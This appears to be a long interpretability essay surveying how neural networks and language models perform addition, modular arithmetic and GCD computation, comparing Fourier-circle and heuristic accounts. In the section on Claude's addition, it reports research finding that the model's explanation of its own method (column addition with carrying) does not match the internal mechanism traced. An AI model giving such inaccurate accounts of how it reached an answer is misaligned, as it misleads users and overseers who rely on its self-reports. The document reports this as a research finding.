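Llama's neurons are also well suited to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, because adding angles requires multiplying two quantities. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function similar to the ReLU, and multiplies the results. In the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons used one weighted sum mainly for the starting time and the other mainly for the number of hours to add. One neuron of period 5 combined a signal for starting times that are multiples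 of 5 with a signal for numbers of added hours that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5.

Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that this arrangement is linked to multiplication. The link is less clear for ordinary addition, where all 28 neurons mixed the two inputs in both weighted sums. They also do not explain how later layers convert 14 to February. The model cannot simply be using a general ability to take remainders, because it does badly when asked directly for a sum modulo 12.

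### One mechanism or two?

The two camps often give different names to the same pattern. A neuron that fires when a result is even is a heuristic neuron by Nikankin and colleagues' definition, but it is also a Fourier neuron of period 2, because its activity repeats every two numbers. Several, but not all, of the rules they reported can also be described in Fourier terms.

| Heuristic rule | Description in terms of circles |
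|---|---|
| The result is even | Period 2 in the result |
| An operand leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | Period 5 in that operand |
| The sum has 6 as its tens digit | A pattern that repeats every 100 |
| The sum is between 240 and 270 | No single circle |
| The result is a multiple of 8 | None of the six periods |

The trigonometric view fills the main gap in the heuristics account by explaining how a neuron can respond to features of the result. If earlier layers have already placed a + b on circles, a later neuron can respond to the sum's position on one of them. The view also explains why some neurons respond to a single operand, since the model needs the positions of a and b before it can add their angles.

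Some of the evidence for each account fits the other equally well. Nikankin and colleagues showed that removing the neurons that match a prompt's rules does exceptional damage. But if the model adds by trigonometry, those neurons would also be the ones whose waves peak near the right answer. Errors of 10 fit the trigonometric account, but a bag of heuristics with strong rules about last digits and weak rules about size would produce them too.

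Whether a mechanism is called an algorithm or a set of heuristics can depend on the level at which it is described, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) show in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They call Llama's addition circuit a general and reliable algorithm, while noting that each of its parallel circles is ambiguous alone. They call the way Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 a coalition of heuristics. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another finds that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Yet in both models, several incomplete constraints combine to single out one answer.

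The accounts differ on how the neurons relate to one another. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules. Independent rules would not be expected to share a geometry, but the neurons of period 5 in Llama3.1-8B write to the same plane, and their arrows combine into a single direction. The circles also predict partial responses. A pure wave of period 5 that peaks at numbers with remainder 4 has a height of 1 there, 0.31 at remainders 3 and 0, and −0.81 at remainders 1 and 2. An all-or-nothing rule would give the same response at the other four remainders. The cosine fits in GPT-J favour the graded pattern, though they recovered only about three-quarters of the neurons' performance.

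However, individual neurons do not always follow a pure wave. Feucht and colleagues report that the "even" neuron in Llama3.1-8B fires only when both inputs are even. A neuron that followed a pure wave of period 2 in the sum would respond the same way to two odd inputs, whose sum is also even. A narrow rule describes this neuron better, and the circle appears only in the combined output of several neurons.

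Feucht and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues among the researchers who had isolated components for arithmetic, and as a precedent for grouping neurons. They do not present their own result as a refutation of the heuristics account. They are more critical of earlier work on Fourier features, including work by Zhou and colleagues and by Kantamneni and Tegmark, which they say concentrated on how models represent numbers and did not show how neurons compute with those representations. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a role but call them "only a partial view", since the models also use other features, and some heuristics rely on Fourier features.

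Range neurons are the clearest example of what trigonometry leaves unexplained. Zhou and colleagues found that slow waves can favour numbers of roughly the right size, but a wave of period 100 that peaks at 255 also peaks at 155 and 355. A neuron that fires only between 240 and 270 therefore needs something more, such as the straight line in the helix or a wave with a longer period. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may instead be parts of digit circuits. On this reading, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to the group that produces the hundreds digit. This explanation fits ranges that coincide with a digit, but not the range from 240 to 270.

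The neuron for multiples of 8 is also unexplained. It came from subtraction, which Feucht and colleagues did not study, and the helix fits multiplication and division less well than addition. No one has matched the two descriptions neuron by neuron, and they come from different models. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, while Feucht and colleagues studied its successor. Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed that some important addition neurons in Llama3-8B had patterns unlike any they had identified in GPT-J.

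## The argument that three properties are being confused

A neuron that responds to even results is a heuristic in one account of language model addition and part of a circle in the other. One explanation for such disagreements is that the question "algorithm or heuristics?" asks about several properties at once. The argument runs as follows:

1. Precision, generality and intuitiveness are logically independent, so a mechanism can have some of them without the others.
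2. Real mechanisms do combine them in different ways.
3. In the contrast with heuristics, the word "algorithm" suggests all three together.
4. The question therefore has no single answer for a mechanism with only some of the properties, and researchers go wrong if they treat evidence for one property as evidence for another.

No two of the three properties guarantee the third, as shown by three ways of adding numbers, each lacking a different one. A lookup table of one-digit sums is exact, and familiar to anyone who memorised one at school, but it has no entry for 36 + 59. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten is also familiar and works for numbers of any size, but it gives 100 instead of 95. The Clock gives the right answer even for pairs that were missing from its training set, but few people would think of adding with cosines on five circles.

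The table compares these mechanisms with three others.

| Mechanism | Precision | Generality | Intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| School column addition | Exact | Whole numbers of any length | High for anyone who learned it |
| The Clock, modulus 113 | Exact, with a wide margin | All pairs after training on 30% of them, but only 113 numbers | Mixed: a turning hand is familiar, five circles at once are not |
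| Lookup table | Exact for stored sums | None beyond them | High |
| Rough size estimate | Low | Numbers of any size | High |
| One neuron for results from 150 to 180 | Low: cannot choose among 31 answers | About one subtraction in eleven | Mixed: easy to state, but nobody learns to subtract this way |
| Transformer for greatest common divisors | Right for 84.7% of random pairs | New pairs up to a million, but only 13 of the first 100 divisors | Mixed: schools teach the likely tests, but not this use of them |

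Beckmann and Queloz separate the two parts of precision, reliability and margin. They describe a single slow circle as accurate, because the right answer scores highest, but imprecise, because the neighbouring answers score almost as high.

### A network whose mistakes follow a rule

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two others, each up to a million and given as a string of digits. There are a trillion possible pairs, so nearly all the test pairs were new to the networks.

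With ordinary base-10 digits, three rules describe the answers:

- The network gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same greatest common divisor.
- It is right only when that divisor is a product of one number from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and one from 1, 5 and 25.
- Otherwise, it gives the largest such product that divides the right answer.

For example, the greatest common divisor of 150,015 and 300,045 is 15. The rules predict that the network will answer 5. For 120,012 and 240,036, the right answer is 12 and the predicted answer is 4.

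Because 2 and 5 are the prime factors of 10, a number's last digit shows whether 2 or 5 divides it, and its last two digits show whether 4 or 25 does. The final digits give no information about divisibility by 3 or 7. Charton inferred from the network's answers, without examining its weights, that it tests the final digits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends this kind of evidence, arguing that patterns of failure can point to a particular algorithm. However, a different internal procedure could produce the same pattern.

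The network is 84.7% accurate even though it can find only 13 of the first 100 divisors, because small divisors are much more common than large ones. Two random numbers have k as their greatest common divisor with probability 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for k = 1, so a program that always answered 1 would be right 61% of the time. Adding up the probabilities for all the divisors that the rules allow gives 84.3%, close to what Charton measured.

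Charton also varied the mix of training examples. The table shows the results for base 10, where an epoch is 300,000 examples.

| Training examples | Accuracy on random pairs | Divisors found, out of the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 84.7% | 13 |
| More small numbers | 97.6% | 48 |
| More small numbers and more large divisors | 94.3% | 65 |
| All divisors from 1 to 100 equally common | 81%, 6% and 4% in three successive epochs | 14 or 15 |

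Adding more large divisors to the training examples raised the number of divisors the network could find from 48 to 65, but lowered its accuracy on random pairs. Whether the network appears to have improved therefore depends on which of the two is measured.

The network in the last row still sorted pairs into groups by their final digits. It put divisors such as 1, 3, 7 and 9 in the same group, but its answer for the whole group kept changing, from 1 at one epoch to 11 or 19 at the next, and then to 73. In ordinary training, 1 is the best guess because it is by far the most common divisor in this group, but when all divisors are equally common, no guess is better than the others.

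Generality doesn't guarantee legibility either. A similar network that used base 1000 eventually found 95 of the first 100 divisors, more than any network that followed the three rules. But it was right for only 43% of the pairs whose greatest common divisor was 1, and Charton could no longer explain its predictions. The base-10 network trained on random pairs found far fewer divisors, yet a reader who knows the rules can predict nearly all its mistakes.

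### How published descriptions mix the properties

Nikankin and colleagues introduce robust algorithms with the example of "children learning vertical addition". That method is exact, works for numbers of any length and is familiar, so the example does not show which of these properties makes it an algorithm. A network that used the Clock would also have an exact method, but an unfamiliar one. Nikankin and colleagues do not require familiarity, however, and mention that a model might also develop a novel approach.

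A later passage in "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" treats a lack of precision as a lack of generality. The paper says that the bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B "does not generalize perfectly", because the model gets some prompts wrong, and contrasts this with a "genuine algorithmic approach". But these errors occur on the same kind of prompt used to find the mechanism. Without knowing which sums appeared in the training text, we cannot tell whether the model fails specifically on new sums or is unreliable in general. Larger numbers or other formats would test generality more directly.

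Descriptions of intuitiveness also conflict. *Modular addition without black-boxes* calls the Clock a "human-intuitive algorithm", while Goodfire writes that using circles to represent a number "probably seems like an alien solution", though it adds that the technique is common in mathematics. The Clock came from a network trained on modular addition, where circles are a natural choice, while Goodfire was describing how Llama 3.1 8B represents ordinary numbers. Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither is evidence about how often the network is right or which inputs it can handle.

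### Claude's addition and its explanation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model's individual neurons were hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for its MLPs built from 30 million features, units that often respond to a single recognisable pattern. They then identified which features led to the answer 95.

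"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel pathways that a model uses for addition. One estimates the size of the sum. In this pathway, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates another for sums near 92. The other pathway computes the last digit. There, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates another for sums that end in 5.

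An imprecise mechanism and an incomplete one can combine into a precise one. Here, one pathway estimates the answer as 92, and the other gives only its last digit, 5. Numbers that end in 5 are 10 apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to choose between them. The estimate is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95.

Part of this method is familiar. Lindsey and colleagues compare the step that finds the final digit 5 from 6 and 9 to the table of one-digit sums that many people memorise. Unlike column addition, the method needs no carrying, because the estimate covers the whole sum. Beckmann and Queloz see a closer resemblance and compare the features for final digits to the way people carry.

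When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described column addition, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process during training. The explanation describes an exact, general and familiar method, but it is not evidence of whether the mechanism that produced 95 has any of these properties.

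Other evidence shows that part of the mechanism is quite general. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In an astronomical table, for example, an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted an end time of minute 45.

The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the feature affected the answer.

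The model can also use such features for intermediate steps. In (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also feed later features that lead to the right answer, 27.

These examples may not be representative. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Their substitute network also reproduces the original imperfectly.

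### Clean mechanisms and clean neurons

So far, "clean" has described a mechanism that is precise and compact as a whole. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* applies the word to networks whose individual neurons are understandable, mostly because each has one main job.

Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, calling them its two poles. He estimates that in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. These figures depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as a single job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

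The count also depends on whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect in both cases, even though the inputs look unrelated. Judging by effects, they found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

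*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, concludes that neurons are easy to describe and predict, and also sparse, meaning that a model needs only a small share of them at any one time. In the model tested, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts chosen for each token raised the loss by 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 other tests of open models of different sizes and measured how many neurons each model needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. Whether larger models are cleaner by this measure depends on whether one counts the share or the number.

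None of these measures shows whether a mechanism as a whole is precise or compact. The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied for each operation could each have one clear job, such as detecting results from 150 to 180, and still form a large and unreliable collection. A compact mechanism could also run on neurons that do other work. The two meanings happen to agree in the modular addition network, where most neurons mainly follow one frequency and a formula with five frequencies describes the network's answers.

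### Do the properties go together in practice?

One could object that the properties, though logically independent, usually occur together in trained networks. A compact rule has little room for exceptions, so it tends to treat new cases like old ones. Beckmann and Queloz note that networks usually become less complex internally during grokking, as they replace memorised examples with a more general solution.

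They also describe an analysis by Merullo and colleagues, who looked for weights in language models that matter only for particular inputs. Removing these weights suppressed recitation of memorised text and recall of facts, but left logical reasoning largely intact. The weights that many inputs share therefore seem to support more general abilities. If so, we have reason to expect a compact mechanism to work on new inputs.

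Compactness is a good reason to expect a mechanism to be general, but not to expect it to be exact or familiar. "Always answer 1" is a more compact rule for greatest common divisors than anything Charton found, and it applies to every pair, yet it is wrong 39% of the time. Training rewarded the modular addition network for right answers and small weights, not for using a method people know.

A mechanism can also be general without being compact. Charton's base-1000 network found 95 of the first 100 divisors without following any simple rule Charton could identify. Beckmann and Queloz themselves warn that success across a wide range of tasks does not show whether a model relies on unifying principles or on many shallow heuristics.

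### Does the answer depend on the level of description?

Column addition is a single procedure, but each of its steps uses a memorised one-digit sum. Someone who described only those steps might call it a collection of facts. Beckmann and Queloz describe the Clock in both ways. They present it as an example of a model discovering a general principle, but later compare its five frequencies to the many parallel mechanisms in language models.

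Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and the most useful level depends on what they want to explain. On this view, "algorithm" and "heuristics" could both be right at different levels, and we would not need to distinguish three properties.

Levels explain how one network can fit both labels, but the properties remain distinct even at a single level. A lookup table and a rough estimate are both complete methods of addition, and they differ in precision and generality however one describes them.

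The objection does show that researchers need to specify whether they are assessing one component or the whole mechanism. A single circle with 113 numbers has a tiny margin, but the Clock gets a wide one by combining five frequencies. Similarly, a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 isn't enough to determine the exact answer, even though the model that contains it gets nearly all subtractions right.

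A circuit can also be more reliable than the model that contains it. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on how language models judge whether an argument is logically valid. One circuit processed the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the premises could override it. Finding a precise circuit in a model therefore doesn't show that the model's answers are precise.

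The way people describe a complete network does not change how often it is right, or on which inputs, but it does change how intuitive its computation is. "Turn the hand" and "add up five cosines" describe the same computation, but the first sounds much more familiar.

Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change a network. These aims can favour different mechanisms. People who rely on a network's answers need precision. But the errors of Charton's base-10 network trained on random pairs follow simple rules, so people who want to anticipate mistakes may be better off with it than with a network that finds more divisors but errs unpredictably.

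### Is "algorithm" already a technical term?

Computer scientists can call a procedure an algorithm without implying that people find it natural. Charton calls the method a network learns for finding greatest common divisors a "sieve algorithm" and notes that it is unrelated to Euclid's. The network learns to test for one prime, or prime power, at a time. Each new test splits the existing groups of number pairs into pairs that pass and pairs that do not.

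In one run with base 1000, the loss had been flat for about 100 epochs when the network began to recognise 3 as a divisor. Its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% in five epochs, and it then learned multiples of 3. Charton's use of "algorithm" does not depend on familiarity. Zhong and colleagues also apply the word to both the Pizza and the Clock, so the charge of confusion does not apply to either paper.

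However, the technical meaning of "algorithm" doesn't require precision or generality any more than it requires intuitiveness. Charton's sieve is an algorithm even though it gives 5 when the right answer is 15. A trained network carries out a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so in this sense the bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B is an algorithm too. When Nikankin and colleagues deny that the model uses a "single, cohesive algorithm" or a robust one, the contrast must therefore come from the adjectives rather than the word "algorithm".

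"Robust" concerns precision and generality, which are two of the three properties, but "cohesive" concerns how the parts fit together, which is not. The argument therefore cannot resolve whether Llama's neurons form an unordered collection of rules or work together on a shared set of circles. Researchers could still disagree about that even if they agreed on how precise, general and intuitive Llama's addition is. Only experiments on how the neurons interact can settle it.

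## Whether the clean description is exact

Modular addition networks are small enough that researchers can check how the neurons interact on every possible input. The Clock formula is right for every pair of numbers, but some networks that solve the same task use a method that is unreliable on any one circle. Their individual neurons are even less reliable, but the networks as a whole still get every answer right.

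### Adding by averaging

Attention can do part of the multiplication that the Clock requires, because its weights change with the inputs. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that both inputs always counted equally, the networks could only average a and b before the MLP, and they used the Pizza.

The Pizza starts like the Clock, by placing a and b on a circle of frequency k. Attention then averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. With w = 2πk/p as before, that midpoint is

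cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second bracket gives a direction, at half the angle of the sum. The first factor sets the midpoint's distance from the centre. When this factor is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to determine which line.

To do that, it must double the half-angle. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough, and a pair of ReLUs can compute an absolute value. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is approximately cos(w(a + b)) multiplied by the distance from the centre. The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. The last step scores the candidates as the Clock does, so that

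score of c ≈ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The factor is 1 when a = b and close to 0 when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint is the same whether the sum is 8 or 10. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close.

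This example again uses p = 13, with frequencies 1 and 5, and adds 9 and 3, which differ by 6. At frequency 1, the points for 9 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, and the circle keeps only 12% of its signal. At frequency 5 they are closer together, and that circle keeps 57%. The table gives these factors for every difference, along with the margin if the network follows the formula exactly and adds the two circles' contributions. Differences from 7 to 12 repeat the rows for 6 down to 1.

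| Difference between a and b | Factor at frequency 1 | Factor at frequency 5 | Margin with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The circles compensate for one another's small margins. For a difference of 6, frequency 1 alone would give a margin of about 0.014, and adding frequency 5 would make it twenty times as large. The Clock would have a margin of 1.31 in every row.

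Zhong and colleagues saw this dependence in a Pizza network with a modulus of 59. When they reduced its embedding to one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between a and b. Three circles raised it to 91.4%, but were enough for their Clock network to reach 100%. With a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

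Not every network that learns the task has clean circles. Zhong and colleagues measured how closely the main directions of each embedding followed pure waves, and counted a network as circular if it scored at least 99.5%. By this measure, 34% of their one-layer transformers were circular, as were between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those mechanisms for later work.

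### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Eight ReLUs would be enough to compute the absolute values on one circle, but trained networks use over a hundred. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip and colleagues worked out what all these neurons do. Their main example is a Pizza network with a modulus of 59, four main frequencies and 512 neurons.

Almost every neuron follows one main frequency. Its input is a wave with some starting angle, or phase, φ. Its output weights form a second wave, across the candidate answers, and the phase of that wave is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside the factor for the distance between a and b, the neuron adds this to the logit of c:

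ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ).

One such neuron is a poor guide to the answer. Its output weights are fixed, so it favours the same candidates whatever the inputs are, and only the strength of its vote changes. But the phases of the neurons are spread fairly evenly round the circle, and adding up many of them approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

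An integral is the area under a curve, and a standard way to estimate it is to fill that area with narrow rectangles and add up their areas. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the width. With infinitely many evenly spaced neurons, the sum would be exactly two-thirds of the Clock's score.

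The sum over the network's actual neurons differs from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different starting weights. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, and in those networks the error was below 10% for 82% of the circles. Numerical integration is therefore a good but inexact description of most of these networks.

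### How the network repairs its weak cases

The account so far predicts that the logits should follow the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fitted better, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86% for the Pizza. When they kept only the absolute-value half of each ReLU's output, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock 85%, so something else in the network was turning Pizza logits into Clock logits.

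The cause is a second, much weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. Its contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)).

When a and b are nearly opposite on the main circle, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the second wave supports the right answer most strongly where the main wave fails. When a equals b, the second wave works against the right answer, but the main wave is strongest there.

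If the second wave is 0.4 times as strong as the first, the combined factor stays between 0.40 and 0.71, while the Pizza's factor ranges from 0 to 1. In the example with p = 13 and a difference of 6, adding the second wave raises the factor at frequency 1 from 0.12 to 0.51. Because the combined factor varies so little, it is hard to distinguish from the Clock's constant factor.

This repair is common across the 151 networks, where the second-strongest frequency was double the main one in about 84% of neurons. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed extra circles in their Pizza network that follow the same formula, and called them accompanying pizzas. Accuracy was 91.4% with the three main circles and 100% once the three accompanying ones were included, although Zhong and colleagues thought the accompanying circles mattered little to the finished network.

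### How many circles are enough

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these networks as versions of one strategy, which it compares to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, you can identify any number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, since 7 × 13 = 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first narrows the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

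Each of those lists is an exact coset, like those in the discussion of rearrangements. A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of adjacent numbers on a given circle. With p = 13, the numbers within two steps of 3 are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at frequency 1, and 0, 8, 3, 11 and 6 at frequency 5. Only 3 is in both groups. Neither circle has to identify the answer by itself, as long as the groups share only one number.

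McCracken and colleagues prove that neurons of the usual wave form fire only on approximate cosets, or on combinations of them in later layers. They had first expected networks with a composite modulus to use exact cosets and the ordinary Chinese remainder theorem. With a modulus of 66, the networks were more likely to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, but they often learned only one of these, alongside others that give no exact coset. Neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike.

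The analysis also gives a number of circles that is enough for a usable margin. Suppose a network adds m cosines whose frequencies are chosen at random, with n as the modulus. If

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm. For a 90% chance of a margin above a tenth of m, a modulus of 113 requires 6 frequencies, and a modulus of 12,769 requires only 10. The number grows with the logarithm of the modulus because each added circle rules out a share of the wrong answers that remain.

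This guarantee applies to random choices, and a network can do better. The five frequencies in the network of Nanda and colleagues give a margin of nearly half of m. In trained networks, McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs were an exception and used about n/2 frequencies, nearly all of those available. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduced the number, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Their theorem also does not determine how many neurons each circle needs.

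### Reliable answers from unreliable neurons

He and colleagues give an exact formula for what a large group of neurons computes together, in their simpler networks where each neuron squares its input. A single neuron's contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the square brackets points to the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase, so they cancel when the phases are balanced round the circle. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among voters with different biases. If all frequencies have equal numbers of neurons, the total is proportional to

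−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b],

where a square bracket counts as 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p and as 0 otherwise.

With p = 23, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The candidates 6 and 10 each score 4.75, and the other twenty each score −1. The two false peaks remain from the Pizza's weakness because the squared cosine at the front does not cancel. They are always lower than the true peak, so the collective answer is always correct despite this flaw. Larger weights widen the gap as far as necessary.

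To test this, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in trained networks with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power and the exponential. It fell to about 4%, which is chance, with the cube or with no nonlinear function. Like the ReLU, all the successful replacements have an even component, meaning a part with the same value at x and −x. The network therefore doesn't depend on the exact shape of its activation function.

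There is a good case for calling such a network a bag of heuristics rather than an algorithm. Every neuron responds to a simple pattern in the inputs and supports a fixed set of answers, often wrongly. No single neuron determines the result, and the network only adds up their contributions. Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons in Llama3-8B in much the same way.

The argument for calling this an algorithm is that the neurons depend on one another. Each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, and its errors cancel only because other neurons have phases elsewhere on the circle. He and colleagues found that, with the same number of neurons, using fewer frequencies or spacing the phases unevenly reduced the margin. One formula also generates all the neurons for a circle once their phases are known, whereas unrelated rules would have to be listed separately.

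The second answer is a better description of the whole network, while the first describes its parts. If an algorithm required every component to be precise, even the best-understood network would not have one. Finding many imprecise neurons in a language model is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm. It matters more whether their errors cancel in an organised way, which we can't learn from a list of what each neuron responds to.

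### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one mechanism

If second waves can make a Pizza network's scores look like a Clock network's, the two may use the same mechanism. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that they do. They grouped all the neurons of the same frequency and examined the shape those neurons' inputs trace out over every pair of numbers.

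In the first layer, a neuron's input is close to cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products. The inputs form a flat disc, the set of midpoints in the Pizza, if the two phases are equal in every neuron. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. Either way, the inputs cannot form the single circle of summed angles that the Clock would produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

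Their most direct evidence comes from the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. For one of its frequencies, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the inputs formed the same disc shape as in the Pizza network. The Clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which was supposed to identify a Pizza network.

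This conclusion is hard to reconcile with some of the earlier evidence. Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in two attention heads of their network, before the MLP. The two networks of Zhong and colleagues also behave differently from each other. Zhong and colleagues measured each network's distance irrelevance, which is how much the right answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

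The claims are compatible if they concern different stages. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves say that both designs contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like products in later layers and the logits. On this reading, the Pizza describes how the MLP receives its information, and the Clock describes the output scores. Networks then differ in how completely they remove the dependence on a − b between those two stages.

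In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with a range of learning rules, which are procedures for computing and applying changes to the weights. Distance irrelevance was about 0.98 for every rule that led to grokking, so none of those networks was a Pizza by the standard of Zhong and colleagues. This may be partly because the networks had separate weights for a and b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that keeping the two inputs apart produces the torus, where activity hardly depends on the difference between a and b.

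However, the Clock formula fitted the logits only loosely, explaining between 42% and 68% of their variance for most rules and 90% for one. When Sager and colleagues fitted the formula to the training pairs for two of the rules, it answered every unseen pair correctly, although one set of networks averaged only 97.6%. That test is easier than it sounds, because the formula can depend only on a + b − c and so is right for every pair if the network favours the right answer on average. The remainder correlated only weakly (0.235) between networks with different starting weights, which is better evidence that it is noise.

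Sager and colleagues also show that the number of neurons in use is a poor guide to the algorithm, because a compact formula can run on a small or a large share of a network, depending on how training went. With a standard learning rule, the computation was spread over the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When they gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, the figure rose to 254, and the periodic computation was still there. The more spread-out networks also survived more damage. When neurons were removed in a deliberately harmful order, accuracy fell below 50% after 61 deletions, compared with 23 in the standard network.

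### Grading an explanation by proof

An explanation that accounts for 98% of the variance might still miss the inputs where the network fails. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter test, which uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Wu and colleagues later applied this test to group networks. The proof is judged by its length, measured as the computation needed to check it, and by how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy.

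A proof's length and the strength of its guarantee don't depend on whether people find the mechanism natural. A proof based on cosines is as good as one based on column addition if it is as short and guarantees as much. People still need insight to find an explanation, but not to judge it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation of a network, however researchers arrived at it.

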